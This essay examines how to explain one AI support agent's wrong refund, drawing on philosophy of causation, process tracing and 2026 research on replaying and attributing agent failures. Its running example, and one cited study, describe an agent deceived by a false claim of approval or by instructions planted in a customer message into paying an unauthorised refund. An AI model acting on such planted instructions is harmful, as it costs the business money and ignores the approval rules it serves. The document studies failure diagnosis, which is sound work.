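Pearl uses structural equations both to predict the effects of a decision and to explain a past outcome. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, considers this inappropriate. To choose an index for next week, the shop needs only the failure rate under each. Potential outcomes that nobody can observe together don't help with that decision, though the shop does need them to explain the past refund. In Dawid's view, that explanation depends partly on choices that no data can settle.

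One of these choices is whether to assume that each conversation has a fixed outcome under each index. Pearl's equations imply that it does, once the model includes every background fact that matters. Dawid and Musio reply that the list of those facts would have to be "fantastically rich". They describe an alternative in which the actual and imagined worlds share some background facts, but chance operates separately in each.

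The trial results are fully consistent with two very different probabilities that the new index caused the wrong refund, depending on whether outcomes are random or fixed. If all conversations carry the same risk and chance operates separately in the imagined world, the agent would have had only a 10 in 10,000 chance of paying with the old index, so the probability of causation is 0.999. If each outcome is fixed instead, and the new index never prevents a wrong refund, the probability is 0.67.

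Dawid and Musio call the decision about what the two worlds share "a matter of imagination rather than science". In their example, American states sued tobacco companies for hiding the dangers of smoking, to recover the cost of treating smokers. The companies could reply that if they had told the truth, people would have lived longer and cost the health services more. Courts have usually rejected this defence. They compare the actual world with one in which people live as long as they did but are healthier, even though hiding the dangers affected how long people lived. The courts chose that comparison as a matter of policy, and could not have derived it from a study of smokers.

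Tian and Pearl argue that counterfactual claims can be tested against data. In their example lawsuit, the drug's manufacturer dismisses talk of what would have happened to Mr. A as "purely metaphysical", but the combined data prove the manufacturer wrong. The no-prevention assumption also has a consequence that an investigator can check. If it is true, the death rate among people who choose for themselves whether to take the drug must lie between the trial's death rates without the drug and with it. Tian and Pearl also defend assuming fixed outcomes for machines and patients, whose relevant characteristics stay fairly constant. They admit that this assumption fits economies less well and does not fit quantum systems at all.

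Their example refutes the claim that counterfactuals have no empirical content. But it doesn't show that rates can settle an ordinary case, because the upper and lower bounds in an ordinary case differ. Dawid seems to me to be right on that point.

But his alternative also has a serious problem when failures are rare. In the shorter conversations, the agent pays 10 wrong refunds per 10,000 under either index. If chance operates separately in the imagined world, and these conversations all carry the same risk, the probability that the new index caused one of those refunds is still 0.999. By that reasoning, almost any harmless change would count as the cause of almost any rare failure, because a fresh draw without the change would probably have turned out well, even though a fresh draw with it would have turned out well just as often.

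## What each inference takes from general laws and from the record of the case

An investigator who gives a single probability that the new index caused the invented refund has to make assumptions that no trial can confirm. So anyone who explains a single failure adds something to the facts of that failure. Philosophers have long argued about whether those additions must include general laws.

In *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942), Carl Hempel argued that general laws have much the same function in history as in the natural sciences, contrary to the view of many historians that they described particular events and had no use for laws. For Hempel, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular conditions. His example is a car radiator that cracks on a cold night. The conditions are that the car stood in the street, that its iron radiator was full of water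 with the lid screwed on tightly, that the temperature fell from 39°F to 25°F, and that the metal could withstand only a limited pressure. The laws are that water freezes below 32°F at normal air pressure, and that its pressure rises as it freezes in a closed space. The crack can be deduced only from the conditions and the laws together.

Hempel knew that historians seldom state any laws, and he thought this was because the laws were too familiar to mention or too hard to state precisely. *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel, 1962) also allows explanations that use statistical laws, which make an event probable instead of certain. But under the new index the agent pays a wrong refund in only 30 of every 10,000 conversations, so a wrong refund in this conversation was improbable. If an explanation has to make the event probable, the index cannot explain the refund, even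 if the index caused it. Michael Scriven raised this objection with the example of paresis, a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and only a minority of them. Syphilis explains a patient's paresis, although a doctor who knew about the syphilis would have predicted that the patient wouldn't get it.

### Explanations that cite no law

In *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), William Dray considered a historian who says that Louis XIV died unpopular because his policies harmed France. A follower of Hempel might say that this assumes a law that rulers whose policies harm their countries become unpopular. The historian can deny the law, because some such rulers stay popular, and still keep the explanation. The follower can then add conditions, such as long wars and religious persecution, but each one narrows the law until it covers only Louis XIV. Reference classes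 shrink in the same way when a statistician matches a case on more details.

Dray thought that people often explain an event by tracing the steps that led to it. A mechanic who blames a seized engine on an oil leak can add that the oil drained away, the piston ran dry against the cylinder, and friction heated the metal, which expanded until the piston stuck.

Scriven made a similar point about the ink stain on the carpet. The man who knocked over the bottle knows why the carpet is stained, and hearing the laws of motion could not make him any surer. In Scriven's view, general knowledge supports an explanation when somebody challenges it, but is not part of the explanation. An investigator who has to persuade a supplier or a court should expect a challenge, so the difference between Scriven's view and Hempel's matters less in practice.

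C. J. Ducasse had gone further in 1926 by denying that causation itself involves laws. He defined the cause of a change as the only other change that happened next to it immediately beforehand. If a brick hits a window and the window breaks, the impact was the cause, whatever happens to other windows. But if a canary was singing nearby, its sound waves reached the glass at the same moment, so the definition counts them as part of the cause, an awkward consequence that Ducasse discussed himself. To rule them out, an observer needs to know something about other windows. Logs also contain many events that merely coincide with the cause. Just before the agent paid, it received the memo about managers' discretion, but also the date, the customer's name and several harmless passages.

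In *Causality and determination* (2002), a republished lecture from 1971, Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an effect derives from its cause, and that the cause need not make it inevitable. *Causality and derivativeness* calls this the obvious but neglected core of causation. In an example Anscombe took from the physicist Richard Feynman, someone wires a bomb to a Geiger counter near radioactive material, so that the bomb explodes if the counter reaches a certain reading. Nothing determines whether the counter will reach it, but if the bomb explodes, the radioactive material caused the explosion. Similarly, if a language model chooses its words partly at random, the memo may have led the agent to pay even if the same memo usually leads to a refusal.

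Donald Davidson took a middle position in *Causal Relations* (1967). He argued that if one event caused another, some law covers them both, but we can claim that one caused the other without knowing the law, and the law may describe the events in quite different terms. Four years earlier, he had given the example of a hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper that causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another. Nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13, and Davidson thought it only slightly less ridiculous to look for one connecting hurricanes with catastrophes.

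If Davidson is right, the shop can claim that the index caused the refund without believing in any law about indexes and refunds. The exact law, if there is one, is about the numbers inside the language model and how the software turns them into words. But knowing that some law exists doesn't help the shop test the claim. To do that, it needs generalisations it can state and check, even rough ones, unless it can run the model itself instead.

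### Which facts stay the same

Even a counterfactual about a single case depends on general laws, as Nelson Goodman showed in *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals* (1947). We believe that a certain match would have lit if someone had struck it, because dry matches light when struck in air, and this match was dry and in air. But the match did not light. If we keep that fact and imagine someone striking the match in air, the same law implies that the match was wet. We clearly ought to keep the dryness and drop the failure to light, but it is hard to say why. Goodman suggested keeping only the facts that would still have been true if someone had struck the match, but he saw that this rule itself relies on a counterfactual, so it assumes what he was trying to explain.

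He also asked what separates a law from an accident. Every coin in his pocket on VE Day was silver, but a penny would not have turned to silver if he had put it there. Similarly, even if every wrong refund under the old index happened to fall on a weekday, the agent might still have given one to a customer who asked on a Sunday.

Goodman's problem of which facts to keep arises whenever someone rereads a log. When the shop imagines this conversation with the old index, it can keep the words of the agent's first search, because the agent wrote them before seeing any results. But if the agent read the results and then searched again in different words, those words depended on the new index, and running them on the old index would test a conversation that would never have happened. Pearl's equations avoid Goodman's circle because the investigator states in advance what depends on what and then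 keeps everything that does not depend on the index, but the investigator must already know those dependences.

David Lewis relied instead on similarity between possible worlds, and Kit Fine objected that this gave the wrong answers. If President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and a wire fails is much more like ours than a world in ruins, so Lewis's theory seemed to imply that there would have been no war. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), Lewis answered with an order of priorities for judging similarity:

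1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches our world perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid small, local violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity.

A small violation of the laws of nature in Nixon's brain is enough to make him press the button after a past exactly like ours. A second violation, in the wire, would prevent the war, but the world would still not match ours exactly afterward, because Nixon's memory and his fingerprint on the button would remain. Removing every trace would take a large violation. The failed wire therefore adds a violation and makes later events only approximately similar to those in our world.

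For the refund, this means letting events follow their usual regularities after the random draw. We should not imagine a coincidence in which the agent pays under the old index too, just because the shop's accounts would then look the same. But the investigator still has to find out what those regularities are.

### Laws and details in the refund case

Here is what the shop needs at each step of the two inferences:

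| | General laws | Details from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the two failure rates | Conversations behave in a stable way during the trial | The index and the outcome, for thousands of conversations |
| Apply the rates to this refund | The class rates hold for cases like this one; for a single figure, the new index never prevents a wrong refund | Facts that place the conversation in a class, such as its length |
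| Infer the agent's disposition | How agents with each disposition respond to a claim of approval | The lie, the agent's first reply, the memo and the payment |
| Work out the conversation with the old index | The same search returns the same passages; an agent that needs support refuses without it; the tool pays only on request | The search terms, the contents of the old index, the versions and settings |

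Rates can be calculated from a few facts about each of many conversations, but a counterfactual requires a detailed record of the one in question. The two inferences also rely on different general laws. The shop can use the rates without knowing why the new index leads to more wrong refunds, as long as the pattern lasts. If the model's provider replaced the model halfway through the trial, the figures of 30 and 10 would combine results from two agents and might not be accurate for either.

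The counterfactual uses exact rules for the search and the refund tool, but its weakest step, predicting how the agent responds to a passage, depends on a rate. If agents like this one refuse 90% of the time after reading that staff must record approvals, the shop cannot be much more than 90% sure that this one would have refused, unless the log contains more information about this agent.

### Cartwright on evidence about a single case

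Nancy Cartwright, in *How to Learn about Causes in the Single Case*, starts with what a randomised trial shows about individuals. She writes an equation for each one, which for conversation i at the shop would be

O(i) = α(i)T(i) + W(i)

O(i) is 1 if the conversation ends in a wrong refund, and T(i) is 1 if it uses the new index. W(i) is 1 if the agent would give a wrong refund under the old index. α(i) represents the other conditions the new index needs to make a difference, such as a customer who claims approval and an agent that looks for support. α(i) is 1 if the new index would produce a wrong refund, 0 if it would change nothing, and −1 if it would prevent one. The rate of wrong refunds was higher by 20 in 10,000 in the half of the trial that used the new index, so the estimated average of α is 0.002. Since that is above zero, α must be 1 in some conversations. The trial cannot identify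 which ones, so Cartwright calls its evidence anonymous.

She recommends five kinds of evidence for learning about an identified case, and illustrates them with someone who swallows poison, takes an emetic (a drug that causes vomiting) and survives. Few people survive this poison, and the person took no antidote, so other explanations for the survival are unlikely. The person took the emetic before the stomach had absorbed too much poison, which was necessary for it to work. The person vomited, which is the expected intermediate step. The vomit contained a lot of poison, which is an expected side effect if the emetic saved the person. Finally, the remaining symptoms had the timing and severity expected from the poison left in the body.

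An investigator can look for the same things in the refund log. The intermediate step is that the memo appeared in the text given to the model. The condition is that the customer claimed approval. A side effect might be a remark about managers' discretion in the agent's reply. The timing fits if the agent paid only after reading the memo. Other explanations are the hardest to rule out, because the agent might have paid on the customer's word alone.

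In the earlier paper *Single Case Causes*, Cartwright (2015) argues that such evidence can support a causal claim without first establishing a counterfactual. The evidence helps to fill in the equations for one case. Those equations imply counterfactuals, but no particular one has to be true for the causal claim to be true. This is useful when there is a backup cause. If the batch agent would have paid that night anyway, the customer would have received the money even without the chat agent, but the timing and the tool's records still show that the chat agent paid.

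Cartwright accepts that the evidence depends on general knowledge. Vomit containing poison is evidence only to someone who knows what emetics do. But she adds that general principles are not enough. Maxwell's equations will not help someone repair a string of Christmas-tree lights if they don't know how it is wired. She also gives a simplified account of California's attempt to cut class sizes in 1996, after smaller classes had improved results in a trial in Tennessee. She imagines that Tennessee had enough good teachers and spare classrooms. California rushed the change through without them, and results did not improve across the state. Likewise, the new index could be harmless at another shop whose refund tool checks for approvals.

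### Testing for traces

Political scientists have turned similar ideas into a method called process tracing. *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney, 2012) describes it as combining existing generalisations with observations from within one case.

A hoop test looks for a trace that must exist if the hypothesis is true. Finding the trace does not prove the hypothesis, but its absence rules the hypothesis out. In Mahoney's example, the sociologist Theda Skocpol reasons that strong peasant communities need some land and some independence from landlords. Peasants in eastern Prussia had very little of either, so they did not have such communities. In the refund case, one hypothesis is that the new index caused the payment by supplying the memo. If that is true, the memo must be in the text given to the model. If the log contains that whole text and the memo is not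 in it, the hypothesis is false.

A smoking-gun test looks for a trace that would be very unlikely to exist if the hypothesis were false. If the agent gave "clause 7, discretionary goodwill" as the reason for the refund, and that phrase appears only in the memo, then the memo almost certainly reached the agent. If the agent's reason doesn't include the phrase, the memo may still have influenced the decision, because agents do not always repeat what they have read.

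The phrase does not show that the agent would have refused without the memo. Mahoney explains how to connect such a trace to the outcome. If the new index was necessary for the memo to reach the agent, and the memo was necessary for the payment, then the new index was necessary for the payment. The shop can check the first link by searching the old index. To check the second link, it needs to know how agents behave without the memo.

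*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) also lists straw-in-the-wind tests, which make a hypothesis only slightly more or less likely, and doubly decisive tests, which confirm one hypothesis and eliminate its rivals. Collier warns against treating these categories rigidly, because the same trace can be strong or weak evidence depending on what an investigator already knows. Mahoney adds that passing a hoop test supports a hypothesis more if the trace is rare. If the new index returns the memo in almost every conversation, the shop learns very little from finding it in this log.

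In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends newer methods that replace the sharp categories with degrees of probability. Suppose again that the new index never prevents a wrong refund, so that it caused 20 of every 30 wrong refunds. Suppose also that the memo reached the agent in 18 of those 20 but only 2 of the other 10. The index then caused 18 of the 20 refunds with the memo, so finding the memo in the log raises the probability that the index caused the refund from 0.67 to 0.9. The index caused 2 of the 10 refunds without the memo, so a complete log without it lowers the probability to 0.2. The log shows whether the memo reached the agent in this case, but the starting probability and the strength of the clue both come from other cases. Nobody can observe which 20 refunds the index caused, so the shop would have to estimate the 18 and the 2 by testing agents with and without the memo.

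Mahoney points out that the strict tests have the same logical form as Hempel's explanations, because the conclusion follows from a generalisation and some facts. But process tracing also requires a mechanism, since a barometer can predict the weather without explaining it. Mahoney also says that the generalisations can be narrow, and little more than truisms, if they connect neighbouring steps. This answers much of Dray's objection. There may be no useful law about rulers and their popularity, but the mechanic who traced the engine failure still relied on a general fact at each step, such as that hot metal expands.

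### Models of normal behaviour and rare failures

To work out what the agent would have done under the old index, the shop must first infer the agent's disposition from a conversation that went wrong. Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions*, argue that this kind of inference is unreliable if the investigator's model comes from data on normal behaviour. They study cloud services, in which many programs call one another and a fault in one can slow the rest.

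Suppose a server's delay normally rises by 2 milliseconds for each request in the queue, give or take a few milliseconds for unrecorded reasons. The queue rarely exceeds 10, so a model learns this rule from past data. One day the queue reaches 100, the server becomes congested, and the delay is 603 milliseconds, of which 600 come from the queue and 3 from unrecorded factors. The model predicts only 200 from the queue, so in the first of Pearl's three steps it assigns the other 403 to unrecorded factors. An investigator who then imagines a queue of 5, with those factors unchanged, gets 10 + 403 = 413 milliseconds instead of the correct 10 + 3 = 13, and wrongly concludes that the long queue was not the problem.

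Nagalapatti and colleagues propose skipping the first step. The investigator sets the queue to 5 and draws the unrecorded factors at random from their normal range, which gives about 10 milliseconds. They call this an in-distribution intervention because the model only receives values like those in its data. But this method doesn't use anything the record shows about the unrecorded factors on that day.

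For a simple chain of variables, the error of counterfactuals has a proven upper limit that grows with the difference between normal and abnormal data. The limit for interventions grows with the spread of the unrecorded factors. In a small simulation, counterfactuals did well when the true equation was linear, because a straight line learned from normal data still holds far outside the range of that data. They did badly with non-linear equations, though they did slightly better than interventions when the unrecorded factors varied widely.

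Their full method has two stages. It first looks for components that behave abnormally although everything feeding into them is normal, and then asks whether returning each one to normal would have removed the failure. The researchers ran it with interventions in the second stage and again with counterfactuals. The figures are the share of true root causes that each version ranked first, or in the top few when there were several:

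| | With counterfactuals | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PetShop, low latency | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| PetShop, high latency | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| PetShop, temporal latency | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear simulation, one cause | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear simulation, several causes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Non-linear, unrecorded factors recoverable, one cause | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Non-linear, unrecorded factors recoverable, several causes | 0.77 | 0.83 |
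| Non-linear, not recoverable, one cause | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Non-linear, not recoverable, several causes | 0.12 | 0.63 |

PetShop is a public benchmark of slowdowns in a cloud application. Interventions did better there on two of the three kinds of fault, but a simpler method that only looks for abnormal components scored 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00, so the second stage added little. In the simulations, only the last row shows a large difference. The researchers averaged the main simulation results over ten runs, so the small differences may be chance. In the second-to-last row, interventions score 0.60 instead of 0.70 in their main results, which would remove the difference there. The researchers acknowledge that counterfactuals approach the true answer with more data if unrecorded factors simply add to the outcome, whereas the error of interventions stops shrinking.

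The method would not settle the refund case, because the agent would usually refuse under either index if its disposition were drawn again. Dawid's approach has the same weakness. Nagalapatti and colleagues reduce this weakness by requiring a root cause to be abnormal itself. The new index is not abnormal, since half of all conversations used it, but the stray memo might be.

### When the log is incomplete

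The shop can compare rates using only a record of which index each conversation used and how it ended. The comparison still works if some conversations are missing entirely, as long as the losses do not depend on both the index and the outcome. If wrong refunds under the new index tended to crash the logging software, the shop would undercount them and the new index would look safer than it is.

The effect of a missing detail on the counterfactual depends on which detail it is. If the log omits the passages but contains the search terms, and the shop kept that day's copy of the new index, the shop can recover them by repeating the search, because an exact rule connects the terms with the passages. If the shop overwrote the old index without keeping a copy, no rule can recover what that index would have returned.

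A missing record is not evidence that something did not happen. Mahoney says that a hoop test eliminates a hypothesis only if the investigator can show that the trace is definitely absent. In the example with 30 wrong refunds, a complete log without the memo lowered the probability that the index was responsible to 0.2. If the logs never recorded passages, the probability would stay at 0.67. If the software lost the passages in half of the conversations at random, and the shop could not tell a lost memo from one that was never there, 20 of the 30 logs would show no memo. The index would have caused 11 of those 20 refunds, so the probability would be 0.55.

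Several weak traces can make up for a missing strong one if they are independent, because a false hypothesis is unlikely to pass many independent tests by luck. The agent's reply, its summary of the conversation and the reason it entered for the refund may all repeat the same mistaken account, so finding the memo mentioned in all three may give an investigator little more evidence than finding it in one.

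## Running the incident again

The weakest step in the shop's reconstruction was predicting how the agent would respond to the passages in the old index. Nobody can state a law that predicts this, but if the shop still has the same version of the model and the full text the model received, it can change one thing in that text, run the model again, and see what the agent does.

In a replay, an investigator can change what the agent read or did, but not how its developer trained it, because that would mean training another model. The replay must not repeat the harm, so the shop has to connect the agent to a dummy refund tool that records requests without paying any money.

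### Judges who read the transcript

Most explanations of agents' failures still come from people or language models that judge a finished run by reading it and naming the step where it went wrong. But the usual definition of that step is counterfactual. The definition comes from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, and *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states it formally. A step in a failed run is a decisive error if the system would have succeeded had it taken a correct action at that step and continued from there, with everything before the step unchanged. The root cause is the earliest decisive error.

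Under this definition, a step could count as the root cause even if there was nothing wrong with it. For example, the agent's first reply could qualify, because passing the customer to a human at that point would have prevented the wrong refund. The definition also treats the outcome of a changed run as fixed, but most agents choose their words partly at random and may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

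Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of cooperating agents. Software assembled the teams in 126 runs, and people designed them in the other 58. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best judge in 2025 named the labelled step in only about 14% of runs. For the 58 runs with human-designed teams, the figure was 8.77%.

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on Who&When. Jin and colleagues tested others, along with ReCast, a small model they trained to find the labelled step from the internal activations of a larger one. They also used a newer benchmark by Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), *Who&When Pro*. The figures are the share of runs in which each method named the labelled step:

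| | Source | Who&When, software-built | Who&When, hand-built | Who&When Pro, text runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Jin and colleagues | 16.4% | 5.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | Jin and colleagues | 32.0% | 19.0% | 63.6% |
| ReCast | Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Zheng and colleagues | 52.4% | 35.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Zheng and colleagues | 46.0% | 39.3% | – |

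The percentages Zheng and colleagues report imply that they tested only 28 hand-built runs, so Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.6 Terra by one run on those runs. The two teams also used different selections of runs and different prompts, so their rows are hard to compare.

Who&When Pro is more likely to contain real causes because it introduced the errors deliberately. It replayed successful runs exactly up to some step, injected an error there, and kept the result only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with known causes.

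The high scores on this benchmark call for caution, though. Its text runs average about six steps, so guessing at random is right a quarter of the time. ReCast also trained on other runs from the same benchmark. An injected error may be easier to spot than an agent's own, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports cues in Who&When Pro that can let a judge identify the faulty step without checking the work. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes injected and natural errors, the same audit found that a simple classifier tied with GPT-4.1 overall only because its better results on injected errors offset its worse results on natural ones. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer.

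Long runs remain difficult. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the best exact-match rate was 63.2% on short scientific tasks but 26.8% on long programming tasks.

### Restarting failed runs

A judge that agrees with the labels is useful to an investigator only if the labels mark causes. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked whether they do by restarting programming agents from points within failed runs. The researchers rebuilt the computer's state after a given step, returned the recorded messages to the agent, and let it continue from there many times. The share of successful continuations estimates the agent's chance of success from that point. In a failed run, this chance starts at the agent's usual pass rate for the task and ends at zero. The researchers call the step with the largest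 drop the decisive step.

The researchers built these curves for 47 failed runs of one agent, using an average of 331 continuations per run. Four leading models, acting as judges, produced 162 labels for the first mistake in these runs. Only 7 of the labels fell on the decisive drop. Another 67 came before it and 88 after it, including 43 at points where the run was already almost certainly lost. The researchers also tested 95 distinct labelled steps directly and measured no drop at 64 of them. Two of the judges found a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded.

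The labels were also a poor basis for choosing where to restart. Restarting at the point chosen from the curve raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the point a judge labeled lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08.

The figure of 64 probably overstates the judges' errors. The study used as few as 16 continuations on each side of a labelled step. If the agent's real chance of success fell from 50% to 40%, samples of that size would show no drop about a third of the time. The method also compares each step with what the same agent usually does. If the agent misreads a file the same way every time, making it choose again doesn't help, and the curve stays flat at a step a judge may rightly call a mistake. The study mostly avoids hopeless tasks by using those the agent sometimes solves, but only 21 of the 150 tasks met its requirement. It also lost about a quarter of the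 runs it tried to rebuild, because they printed values that changed from one execution to the next.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studies failures that an agent repeats nearly every time. The tasks take place in a simulated back office that handles refunds for an online retailer, and some include outdated policies and false claims by customers. A diagnosing model reads a failed run, chooses one step and proposes one replacement action. The simulator restores the state before that step and carries out the new action, and the original agent continues from there five times. As a placebo, the simulator also repeats the original action at the same step, and the agent continues another five times. The diagnosis's score is the difference between the two success rates.

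Without the placebo, a diagnosis would get credit whenever the agent recovered by itself. The agent did so in only 3.5% of the restarts used to select the 62 failures. The highest-scoring of 13 models, Grok 4.7, proposed actions that raised the success rate by 51.3 points. No difference between any two models remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking means little. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

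An agent that goes wrong at step 10 may still recover if someone supplies the right action at step 40, so finding a step where a repair works does not always reveal the cause. Canale and Soulis accept this and claim only to measure effective interventions, which are what a team needs to prevent failures. But explaining an old failure and stopping a new one turned out to be different skills. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing finished runs but the worst of five at supervising live ones, where it scored 14.5 points lower on the same runs.

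### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's paper describes software that treats an agent's run as a structural causal model. In his main example, which resembles the invented shop's problem, a support agent pays a refund because a customer's message contains planted instructions. The agent decides to pay one step before it calls the refund tool, so blaming the call would be a mistake.

The software offers five interventions, each of which changes one thing and lets the agent decide everything afterwards again. In the refund case they could look like this:

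| Intervention | Example |
|---|---|
| Redraw an action from the same model | Let the agent decide again whether to pay |
| Force an action | Make the agent refer the customer to a manager |
| Replace the result of a tool | Return passages from the old index |
| Edit the history | Delete the false claim from the customer's message |
| Change the model from some step onward | Let another model finish the conversation |

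Redrawing is the simplest method because the investigator does not have to think of a better action, but its results are easy to misread. Suppose the agent greets the customer, searches, decides to pay a refund and calls the refund tool. If the shop redraws the greeting, the agent also searches and decides again, and in many replays it refuses. The greeting then appears to have caused the refund, although redrawing it only gave the agent another chance to decide.

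Shah solves this by looking for the point of commitment, the latest step at which a redraw still changes the outcome by more than chance can explain. He tests this by checking whether the confidence interval for the change excludes zero. Here the point of commitment is the decision, because redrawing it often removes the refund, while redrawing the tool call rarely does. By the time of the tool call, the agent has already written that it will pay.

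The point of commitment an investigator finds can depend on how many replays they run. If redrawing the tool call removes 1% of refunds, 50 replays will probably miss the effect, but several thousand may detect it, which would move the point one step later. The rule identifies when the refund became settled, but not what led to it. To find out whether the memo mattered, the shop has to replace the search result.

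Changing one step at a time also overcounts when two steps cause a failure together. Shah tested this on an artificial model with a failure that occurs only if both of two steps go wrong. His figures imply that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. If one step stays wrong and the software redraws the other, the failure rate falls from 100% to 30%, so each step seems to account for 70 percentage points. The two effects add up to 140 points, but redrawing both steps lowers the failure rate by only 91.

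The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, avoids the double counting. The investigator starts with both steps redrawn, fixes them one after the other as they were in the failed run, and records how much each adds to the failure rate. The average over both orders is that step's share:

| Steps fixed as recorded | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
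| Either one | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

The step fixed first adds 0.21 and the step fixed second adds 0.70. Each step comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets (0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455, and the two shares add up to 0.91. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps, and about zero for a third step that had no effect. Longer runs have too many possible orders to try every one, so the program samples orders at random.

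These results show that the calculations work when the answer is known, but Shah tested them only on small artificial models. He did not compare the causes the program identified with known causes in real agents. His demonstrations also use imitation tools, and he leaves out tools that affect the real world.

### Checking that the replay matches the incident

A replay is weak evidence about an incident if the restored system differs from the one that failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp, who reanalysed ActBench, want a stricter standard of evidence for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. They say anyone making such a claim should either freeze the system before the failure, change only that part of what the agent sees, and let the agent continue, or use a method that has already passed such tests on a representative set of cases. The person making the claim should also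 publish a replay certificate, which is a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and an unaltered reference run. Shah names the idea but reports no such rate, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none in the other replay methods they examined.

They show why the certificate matters using 24 states of a simulated environment in which tool calls sometimes fail at random. A fixed script replaced the language model, so nothing else varied. They saved each state, restored five copies and ran them. The copies agreed with one another for all 24 states, but they differed from the live run for 9 states when 5% of tool calls failed and for 20 states when 20% failed.

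The saved files were identical byte for byte, but they did not record the live run's position in the long fixed sequence from which a computer takes its random numbers. Every copy therefore started from the same wrong place in that sequence. Once the researchers also restored the position, all 24 states matched the live run.

An investigator who compares copies only with each other, or compares only final results, would miss this fault. The final grade never differed in this experiment because the script repeated failed calls until they worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences change what a language model does, so the experiment shows that a replay can be wrong but not how often that would change a conclusion. They found another hidden fault in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing agents. Copying saved database files back had no effect at first because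 the program was still using versions in memory, and it gave no error message.

Incidents are harder to rerun for companies that rent a model from a provider. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model repeated requests with the same text and random seed, and none of four comparable pairs of answers matched, while all 34 pairs matched on a server they controlled. Shah explains that a hosted model's answers can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because the way the server groups requests can cause tiny rounding differences.

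To compare rates, the shop needs restored conversations to end in wrong refunds as often as live ones would from the same point, which may not require an exact match. A certificate for that purpose could be based on comparing unaltered replays with live runs of the same kind. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines which rebuilt AppWorld runs are fit for later analysis, but it does not infer from matching observations that a repair would work.

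### The refund conversation, 200 times over

Suppose the shop passes these checks and replays the refund conversation 200 times in each of three arms. Each replay starts from the customer's message. The customer wrote nothing more before the payment, so nobody has to imitate the customer.

| | Wrong refunds in 200 replays | Lower bound on the probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 80 | – |
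| Old index | 60 | 0.25, for the new index |
| False claim of approval removed | 2 | 0.975, for the claim |

The lower bounds come from the same formula as before, one minus the ratio of the rates, and both upper bounds are 1. The lie was almost certainly a but-for cause of the refund. The evidence that the index was also a but-for cause is much weaker than it seemed from the log, because the agent still pays the refund in 30% of the replays with the old index.

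The starting point affects these numbers. In the third arm, the shop had to start before the agent's first reply, because the agent wrote that reply in answer to the false claim. But in some replays that start there, the agent never promises to check the policy. To test the index alone, the shop could restart after the reply, which would use more of the record and might give a different bound.

Chance also affects these estimates. With 200 replays in each arm, the 95% interval for the lower bound runs from about 0.02 to 0.43 for the index and from about 0.90 to 0.99 for the claim. If the rates stayed the same, 2,000 replays per arm would narrow the index's interval to between 0.18 and 0.31. A small shop might run those replays in a day, but it would need years to collect that many comparable conversations with real customers.

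The two lower bounds add up to 1.225. They can total more than 1 because one refund can depend on both conditions. Of the 80 wrong refunds in the first arm, at least 20 would not have happened with the old index, and at least 78 would not have happened without the lie. These counts add up to 98, which is 18 more than the number of refunds, so at least 18 refunds depended on both conditions.

The shop can use the Shapley calculation to get shares that do not overlap, but it needs a fourth arm with the old index and no false claim. Suppose that arm also produces 2 wrong refunds in 200. The two conditions together then raise the rate from 1% to 40%, or 39 points. If the claim is added first, it adds 29 points and the index then adds 10. If the index is added first, it adds nothing and the claim then adds 39. Averaged over the two orders, the claim's share is 34 points and the index's is 5. These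 shares divide up a difference in rates, not the probability that either condition caused this refund, and a court would not have to divide the bill in the same proportions.

### Replays as a very narrow reference class

The agent generates its responses anew in each replay, so the 80 wrong refunds in 200 replays give a failure rate of 40% for conversations that begin exactly like this one. Too few real conversations would begin this way to measure a rate, but the shop can run as many replays as its budget allows.

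Replays still leave a gap between the bounds because no replay uses both indexes with the same random choices. The shop knows that at least 20 of the 80 refunds depended on the new index, but not whether the actual refund did.

The agent refuses in 70% of replays with the old index, but it also refuses in 60% of replays with nothing changed, so the probability of causation isn't 0.7. Canale and Soulis solve this problem with their placebo. Subtracting the 60% leaves an effect of 10 percentage points for the index and 39 for the claim, which are again differences in rates.

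### Using the same random draws

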